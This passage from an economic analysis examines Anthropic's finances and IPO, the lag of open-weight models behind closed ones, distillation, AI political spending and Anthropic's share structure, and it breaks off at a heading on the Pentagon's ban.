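Anthropic can withdraw from some of these contracts. Tully reports that 70% of the $630 billion in deals listed in the October prospectus was non-cancellable.

Customers have promised Anthropic far less. According to Kahn, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned in June 2026, less than it took in during the second quarter alone. Many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, so part of the $600 million in price cuts and discounts may have made its future revenue more secure.

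The company has also depended on a few large buyers. In 2025, two customers it didn't name each accounted for 12% of revenue, or about $550 million, according to QbitAI, which cites Reuters' account of a draft prospectus. Some investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another programming tool that offers several companies' models. If so, either could have moved its users to a competitor's model without changing its own product.

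Anthropic's customer base has since become much broader. In September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, compared with 950 a year earlier. Customers were free to leave, but Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that those who were already buying a year earlier now spent about nine times as much on average, even counting those who left.

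Anthropic's growth nevertheless slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and other products may be approaching saturation. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown more to model quality, since several of Anthropic's releases disappointed users while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He expected growth to pick up again. His explanation is more encouraging about overall demand for AI, but it also implies that customers respond within months when a rival has better models.

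Anthropic would need revenue of about $175 billion a year to cover annual payments of $116 billion for the compute it has ordered. This assumes that its other costs, excluding the donation charge, stay at about a third of revenue, as they were in the third quarter. The required revenue is 2.6 times its third-quarter pace. Its revenue rose twelvefold in a year.

If revenue instead stopped growing and other costs stayed flat, Anthropic would have about $45 billion a year left for compute. That would be $25 billion less than its compute commitments in the first year and about $71 billion less in each later year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it has since raised about $79 billion by selling shares. Together these would cover the shortfall until about the middle of 2030, if it bought no compute beyond its commitments. Ortutay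 (2026) writes in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the company will probably use up its cash quickly unless it raises more soon. For the cash to run out quickly, revenue would have to fall or the company would have to place large new orders for compute.

Revenue could fall, and even a company with flat revenue would struggle to keep up with rivals whose compute was growing. Anthropic could survive for years without growing and still lose its place at the frontier.

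### What investors paid for the shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on November 18, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, so they received roughly $2 billion of the money.

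CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes a volatile first day, when the price briefly rose above $114, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that the shares rose 11% on December 4 to close at $91.88, which implies a close of about $82.80 the day before, just below the offer price.

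Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which was 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and about 150 times its annualized adjusted operating profit. They were paying for profits the company has yet to make. The sale gave Anthropic more cash than all the revenue it had ever earned.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI had almost three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but the two companies spent similar amounts per dollar of revenue. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, or $2.60 per dollar. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion and had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so it spent at least $2.70 per dollar. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's costs fell to $1.04 per dollar of revenue. A detailed comparison for 2026 probably won't be possible until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, and it doesn't plan to go public until 2027.

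Cape Fear Advisors took OpenAI's figures from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI's operating loss was $20.92 billion and its net loss $60.4 billion. Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's total costs, including about 81% of its cost of revenue. Microsoft's share was roughly $16 billion, more than OpenAI's customers paid it for the whole year. OpenAI could pay its bills only because investors kept supplying money.

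Microsoft had to buy chips and run data centers, so it didn't keep the $16 billion as profit. As a part-owner of OpenAI, its customer, it also bore some of OpenAI's loss.

### Following a customer's dollar

For each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute, 12 cents on the donation charge and about 33 cents on staff and everything else. That adds up to 3 cents more than it took in.

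Most of the 58 cents goes to companies that run data centers, which pass much of it on. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data center. If a cloud company keeps 12 cents, a fifth of what Anthropic pays it, and spends the other 46 cents on data centers, about 37 cents would go to equipment. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, or 56 cents on each dollar. If Nvidia supplied all the equipment at that rate of profit, it would keep 21 cents of the customer's dollar.

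The cloud company's one-fifth share is a guess, and the example leaves out electricity. Nvidia's actual share must be lower, because Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to different chips, partly to depend less on any one supplier. But even if Nvidia supplied only half of the equipment, it would keep about 10 cents, while Anthropic made a loss.

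Nvidia's profits come only partly from what people pay for AI today. Its $65.3 billion profit is two and a half times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in per quarter in August. Cloud companies and other buyers are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and buildings, using profits from other businesses, borrowed money and money from shareholders. Nvidia gets paid when it delivers the chips, so if demand for AI turns out lower than buyers expected, whoever owns the chips or has promised to rent them will lose first. Nvidia would lose later, through smaller orders.

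### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own shares in the company, sell competing AI products and buy its models for their own use. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own compute needs first and could learn about its business from its orders. As shareholders and suppliers, they benefit both when Anthropic keeps more of its revenue, which makes their shares more valuable, and when it spends more on compute, which increases their cloud revenue.

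When a cloud company invests in a developer that buys its compute, demand can look stronger than it is. Suppose the cloud company invests $10 billion and the developer spends all of it on that company's compute. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything yet, and it still has its shares in the developer. If the compute cost $6 billion to provide, the cloud company has in effect paid $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion.

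In every quarter of 2026 so far, Anthropic's customers paid it more than it spent on compute, so it didn't need its suppliers' money to pay them. In 2025, OpenAI did need investors' money to pay Microsoft. It's harder to judge whether Anthropic's revenue will cover its future purchases, because it signed its largest commitments expecting revenue it doesn't have yet.

Other suppliers can leave their contracts more easily. Anthropic's contract to rent SpaceX's data centers runs until May 2029, but according to inter.capital either side can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could use that clause to ask for more money during a chip shortage, and Anthropic could use it to ask for a lower price if chips became plentiful.

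### Does the scarcest input collect the profit?

In economics, rent means earnings above what is needed to keep an input in use or a firm in business, not the fee for renting chips. The usual explanation for Nvidia's profits is that chips are the scarcest input and that rent goes to whoever supplies the scarcest input.

Suppose three developers each want a million chip-hours. After paying all their other costs, A can earn $6 per chip-hour, B $5 and C $4. Providing a chip-hour costs $1.50, including a normal return for the chip's owner. The table compares a shortage, with two million chip-hours for sale, and a surplus, with four million.

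| | Earnings before paying for the chip | Kept in a shortage (price $4) | Kept in a surplus (price $1.50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | $6 | $2 | $4.50 |
| Developer B | $5 | $1 | $3.50 |
| Developer C | $4 | Outbid | $2.50 |
| Chip owner | n/a | $2.50 | $0 |

In the shortage, A and B have to outbid C, so the price rises to about $4. In the surplus, chip owners compete for buyers until the price covers only their costs. The better developer keeps more in both cases because its model is scarce too. If the developers had equally good models in the surplus, they would probably undercut each other, and most of the money they keep in the last column would go to customers instead.

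A contract can also change who collects the rent. If B had agreed on a price of $2 before the shortage began, it would keep $3 an hour instead of $1. In its third quarter, for example, Anthropic bought about half of its compute under multi-year contracts and the other half at short-term prices, which were higher and reduced its profit. The 30% rise in the price of a chip-hour in early 2026 also fits the account.

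Anthropic's earnings from serving customers don't fit as well. Kahn reports that the cost of serving tokens rose 135% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, against revenue of $1.16 billion. Gross margin rose from about 12% to 85% while compute was becoming scarcer. If chip owners had collected all the rent, Anthropic could not have kept most of what its customers paid for each token.

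The rise may have come from Anthropic serving each token with less compute, using its chips more fully, or paying for compute at prices agreed before the shortage. Anthropic also had models that customers were willing to pay a lot for, which would make a leading model a scarce input in its own right. In the example above, this corresponds to moving from C's position towards A's.

After serving customers in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left, but it paid roughly $6.5 billion of that to suppliers for research compute. Anthropic chose to spend this money on building its next models, though it could hardly have stayed at the frontier otherwise. A developer with no close rivals could have spent less and kept the difference.

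Scarcity may not fully explain Nvidia's profits either. Nvidia could also charge high prices because it has few rivals and customers have written their software for its chips. Profits from a shortage should disappear when supply catches up with demand, while profits from weak competition could last much longer. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year and it still kept more than half of it as profit, but demand was also growing very quickly, so this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If Nvidia's profits fell in a year when Google's and Amazon's chips were plentiful, that would be evidence that it had been benefiting from a shortage.

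Chip makers depend on scarce inputs, including advanced factories and fast memory, and the companies that supply these could demand part of the economic rent. A proper test would compare profits at each stage with how hard that stage is to expand. This comparison is difficult to make for the big cloud companies, because their profits from renting chips to AI developers are mixed with those from the rest of their cloud business.

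What customers gain is even harder to measure. A business that pays $1 million for tokens may save $1.1 million or $10 million, and no company's accounts record the difference. The ninefold rise in spending by existing customers suggests that many of them gain more than they pay, but some may just be experimenting and could cut back once they see the results.

Anthropic is trying to keep more of the money by depending less on cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic equips the data centers with chips that it leases or buys. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of lease payments over five years, not counting interest. Anthropic expects this compute to replace the more expensive compute it now buys at short notice. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted by MarketWatch, thinks the company has used capital efficiently so far but expects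 the plan to test that. The leases fix a price during a shortage, so if compute becomes cheaper before they expire, Anthropic will still owe the agreed amount, and a rival that waited will be able to serve the same customers for less.

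## How long does a developer keep a lead it has paid for?

A developer can charge well above its serving costs only until a rival offers something close enough for less. In the earlier example, a developer had a fixed cost of $10 billion for its model, sales of $60 billion a year and serving costs of 50 cents per dollar of sales. That leaves $2.5 billion a month to pay for research and training. Suppose a rival eventually matches the model, and the two undercut each other until prices only cover serving costs. If $m$ is the monthly margin, $T$ the length of the lead in months and $F$ the fixed cost, the model earns

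$$mT - F$$

The developer ends up $2.5 billion short with a three-month lead and $7.5 billion ahead with a seven-month lead. Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about three to ten months. Open-weight models are a natural comparison because any company with chips can host them and compete on price.

### Measuring the gap

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models from different years on one index. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

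A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. The lag at release matters more for a leader's profits, because that is when customers first get the alternative. That lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Ergo.

The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build a working attack on a software flaw. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, counted the lag up to mid-October, but Z.ai had released the model by mid-September, so the lag at release was about a month shorter. Some of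 the scores also come from only a few tests.

Other researchers have compared the models in different ways. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers short tasks and long simulated attacks on computer networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests and eight with private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of spatial reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

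| What the comparison uses | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General index, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
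| Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months | Barry |

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that the usual indexes overstate the abilities of open-weight models. A developer can train on public questions, or on similar ones, without making the model better at anything else. This may be accidental, since the questions are widely available online. Distillation can have a similar effect, because the follower tends to collect the leader's answers to the kinds of problems found in tests.

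The gap between open-weight and closed models also seems to widen on long tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. But the result is consistent with Epoch AI's test of six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as analyzing data and designing graphics. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind than an index suggests for customers who want to hand over a day's work, though customers who only want to sort emails may not notice any gap.

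It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap widened slightly over a similar period. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can finish doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely to me, since open-weight developers can improve quickly by copying only while closed models are ahead.

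### How fast the price falls

A rival can hurt the leader's profits by doing a customer's particular job for less, even if it can't match the leader's newest model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

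The price of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, work that costs $1.00 when only the best model can do it costs 34 cents after three months and 24 cents after four. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it. That premium would be rent from a lead and would last months rather than years. But the same pattern would appear if developers found the easiest technical savings first.

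Leading developers cause some of this fall in price themselves. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) concludes that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leaders' models are getting cheaper too. This is a good reason to expect leaders to keep their customers, but their profits may still fall, because a developer that undercuts its own older model gives up the margin on it unless customers buy much more.

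Open-weight models can still be much cheaper than the closed models they match. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap was far larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. AISI's comparison leaves out the leading developers' newer, smaller models, whose prices a customer could also have considered.

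### How followers catch up with less money

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. The measured lags imply that followers already make up for much of that difference. If the leader has $G$ times the follower's compute, its compute grows by a factor $g$ a year, and the follower matches the leader's old model after $L$ years, then the follower's compute at that point, as a fraction of what the leader had when it reached the same level, is

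$$\frac{g^{L}}{G}$$

With a tenfold gap in compute and fourfold annual growth, a follower four months behind has about a sixth of the compute the leader had when it reached the same level, and a follower seven months behind has a little over a fifth. Followers therefore seem to need only about a fifth to a sixth of the compute that the leader needed. This estimate is rough because it uses a company's total compute as a measure of what went into one model.

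Followers can copy a leader's methods. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before its full details were public. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. But even a follower that learns a method on the day of a release usually has to experiment before training a model with it, and the training might take three months. Leaders can also learn from followers' papers, as with GRPO, the RL method described earlier, which came from DeepSeek.

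Hiring gives followers less of an advantage. Researchers who leave a leader for a follower take knowledge with them, but others move the other way, and leaders can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A follower can also buy similar data later at a lower price. Sellers of RL environments charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights as for non-exclusive ones. If a leader pays $20 million for 10,000 exclusive tasks, a follower willing to share might get comparable ones for $4 million to $5 million. A leader may also drop a task that its model passes 70% of the time, while a follower's weaker model that passes it 20% of the time can still learn a lot from it. The seller has a good reason to offer the follower a discount on such a task, unless the leader's contract forbids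 the sale.

### How much does distillation explain?

Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up. Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill its R1 model into smaller ones, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. At $15 per million tokens, the price in the earlier example, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, or about 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

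The smaller models lose some of the ability, though. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A follower also has to do its own large-scale RL to get a model that reasons well in many settings, because the model has to learn from its own mistakes. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

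American officials give distillation more weight. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used a gray market of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and had teams of developers share premium subscriptions. They call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

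Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

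The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these show how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it improved their models. Even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set, so distillation could be central only to the later stages of training. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original versions of both. The agencies may have meant later versions.

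Z.ai could not easily have distilled Claude Mythos Preview to build GLM-5.3, because Anthropic gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models with similar abilities had arrived within five months. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, attributes this to Z.ai being very good at what it does and having worked on this line of models since 2021. However, the three agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and GPT-5.5 scores almost as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If that is where Z.ai got its help, Anthropic's restrictions could not have prevented it, because a competitor was selling access to GPT-5.5.

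### Reasons a lead might last

Most R&D compute goes to experiments, so leaders can try more ideas because they have more compute. American developers will probably keep this advantage over Chinese ones for some time. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where chips remain scarce. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which better models speed up research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

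The lags in the table are all between released models, so the leaders' unreleased models may be further ahead. A developer that keeps its best model private gives up the sales, but it makes distillation much harder and can still use the model for research.

The work of switching models also protects a leader. A company that has tested one model, connected it to its files and trained its staff to use it won't switch for a small saving. This protection is weaker when the customer buys through a multi-model tool such as Cursor.

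Users also generate data that rivals can't buy. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, rewrites it or gives up, the developer gets some evidence of how well its model did. It can turn that evidence into a score for reinforcement learning, which should improve the model and attract more users, who generate more data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that such training could help closed models pull ahead of open-weight ones.

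Coding tools provide some evidence. In September 2025, Cursor described using RL to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, based on whether users accepted its suggestions. The feature handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect fresh data within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

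That gain is real but narrow, and it went to the company that owned the tool. A developer that only supplies models to other companies' tools may never see whether users accepted the result, which gives Anthropic a reason besides revenue to run Claude Code. Longer tasks are harder to learn from because a user may accept a program that later turns out to be faulty. Many business customers also don't let developers train on their data.

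The returns probably diminish too. Suppose the penalty for having too little user data follows the same kind of formula as the penalty for too little text, $K/U^{\beta}$, where $U$ is the follower's data. A leader with $n$ times as much has an advantage of

$$\frac{K}{U^{\beta}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^{\beta}}\right)$$

If both companies' data grows a hundredfold, the leader still has $n$ times as much, but $U^{\beta}$ rises. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the leader's advantage falls to a quarter of its original size. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has published an exponent for user data. The advantage would last longer if old data quickly went out of date, because each company would then have only its recent users to learn from.

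### Short leads and fast-growing revenue

The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in about eight months of 2026, while open-weight models stayed only a few months behind. These facts are compatible because a few months make a large difference when models improve quickly. Suppose the value of the work a model can do is proportional to the length of the tasks it can finish. If that length doubles every $d$ months and the follower is $L$ months behind, the share of the value that only the leader can supply is

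$$1 - 2^{-L/d}$$

Mozilla's figures are a lag of 4.4 months and a task length that doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which gives the leader a 43% share. If task length doubled only every two years, the same lag would give the leader 12%. The assumption about value is crude, but Interconnects describes much the same pattern, in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and a task becomes far cheaper once an open-weight model can do it.

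The developer in the opening example earned nothing after a rival caught up, because it had no newer model to sell. Leaders avoid this by replacing their models every few months. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so by the time an open-weight model matches one of them, many customers have switched to a newer one. A leader can keep earning rent this way for years, but it has to keep paying for new models, and it can lose customers after one or two disappointing releases.

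Other closed developers are a more immediate threat than open-weight models. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon three points behind. Neither of the leading developers could have charged much more than the other on the basis of that score. They may have avoided a price war partly because compute was scarce. A developer whose chips are already busy gains little by cutting prices to attract customers it can't serve. If chips became plentiful, it would have much more to gain from price cuts.

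## Do models and money give developers influence over governments?

A developer influences a government when officials make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Donations and meetings are easy to count, but neither shows that a decision changed. A photograph in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) shows Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outside the White House with President Trump and other AI executives after a meeting on AI on September 29, 2026. Four days earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's ban on using Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, the company was still fighting the ban in court.

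### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan (2026) cites in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Anthropic took in about that much every ten hours in the third quarter. The total doesn't include what companies spent on lobbying officials directly.

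The money came from two networks with different aims. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its biggest donors. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them.

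Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. People at the two leading developers were therefore paying to promote opposite policies, and some of their spending canceled out.

The most expensive race was a June Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, finished second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries.

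Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but it is hard to find a policy change that followed. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, so defeating Bores could not stop it. The race is poor evidence that money decides elections, because Bores's side spent nearly twice as much and lost. Bores thinks the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

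After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Supporting a candidate who will win anyway can't change who sits in Congress, but it may make the new member more willing to take the network's calls.

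Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had attacked her closeness to the industry by calling her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the Republicans it backed also did badly. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so a national swing probably explains more of these defeats than AI money does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

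The money may have had effects that don't show up in election results. Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. The method is to raise a very large fund, attack a few opponents, and support friendly candidates in both parties. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. But the threat is weaker if Leading the Future's support loses its own candidates votes.

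Outsiders also can't trace all the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to a request for comment.

A vote in Congress on whether to override state AI laws would be a clearer test. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and would have to persuade a Congress that Democrats control.

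### Deciding who may use Claude Mythos

Customers of a closed model never receive a copy of it, so the developer can choose its customers, block particular kinds of request and close accounts.

Anthropic uses this control to offer its strongest model in two forms. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Only selected cybersecurity defenders could use the earlier Mythos Preview.

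There is a good safety reason for this, since a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. But it also means a bank or government agency that wants the best help protecting its own systems has to ask Anthropic for it.

How much leverage this gives Anthropic depends on what the customer would lose without the model. Let $V$ be the model's value to the customer each month, $A$ the value of the best alternative, $L$ the number of months until an alternative catches up, and $S$ the cost of switching. Losing access costs the customer

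$$(V - A)\,L + S$$

and the customer should not give up more than this to keep it. Suppose a bank saves $10 million a month by using Mythos, would save $8 million with the next best model, and would have to spend $6 million to switch. If $L$ is five, about as long as rivals took to match Mythos Preview, the bank would lose $16 million. If it had no alternative at all for five years, it would lose $606 million.

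A developer whose models are only briefly ahead of its competitors' has little leverage over customers that can switch easily, but governments often can't. When the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products in March 2026, it allowed up to 180 days, which suggests that it depended on Claude in at least some of its systems.

To use this leverage, a developer also has to be willing to turn the customer away. That costs it revenue, and a government can respond in ways that a bank can't.

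### Raising money without giving up control

Whoever controls the company controls access to its models. Selling shares normally dilutes that control. If founders own 60 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 100 new shares to the public, the founders' portion of the vote falls from 60% to 30%. Anthropic avoided this by creating five classes of stock, which separate votes from profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
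| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
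| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. By these figures, the co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and still a majority of the votes.

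The co-founders have to use that majority together. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's Class A shares. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

The trust elects and can remove most of the directors, and this power has no end date. The founders' share normally determines who fills the other seats. The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't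 order Anthropic to accept or refuse a customer, but they can replace directors who handle such decisions badly.

It is less clear what would happen if the trust and the founders disagreed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and thinks the trust is better suited to ensuring good corporate governance than AI safety.

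Anthropic disclosed all of this to investors in its prospectus, which said that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. Investors still bought the shares, which closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Demand was strong enough that Anthropic didn't have to offer buyers control.

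Such terms have become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Companies with unusually good prospects are probably the ones that can insist on such terms, so the difference doesn't show that investors benefit from having fewer votes.

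Investors without votes can still refuse to buy more shares. Anthropic has promised to spend far more on compute than it has in cash, so it may well need to raise money again. If it were short of cash then, new investors could ask for board seats or votes in return, and the founders might have to agree.

Anthropic's structure matters to governments because it lets the company turn down a profitable contract that most of its shareholders want. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But the founders' votes protect them only from other shareholders, and a government can still put pressure on the company, as Anthropic found in 2026.

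### The Pentagon's ban

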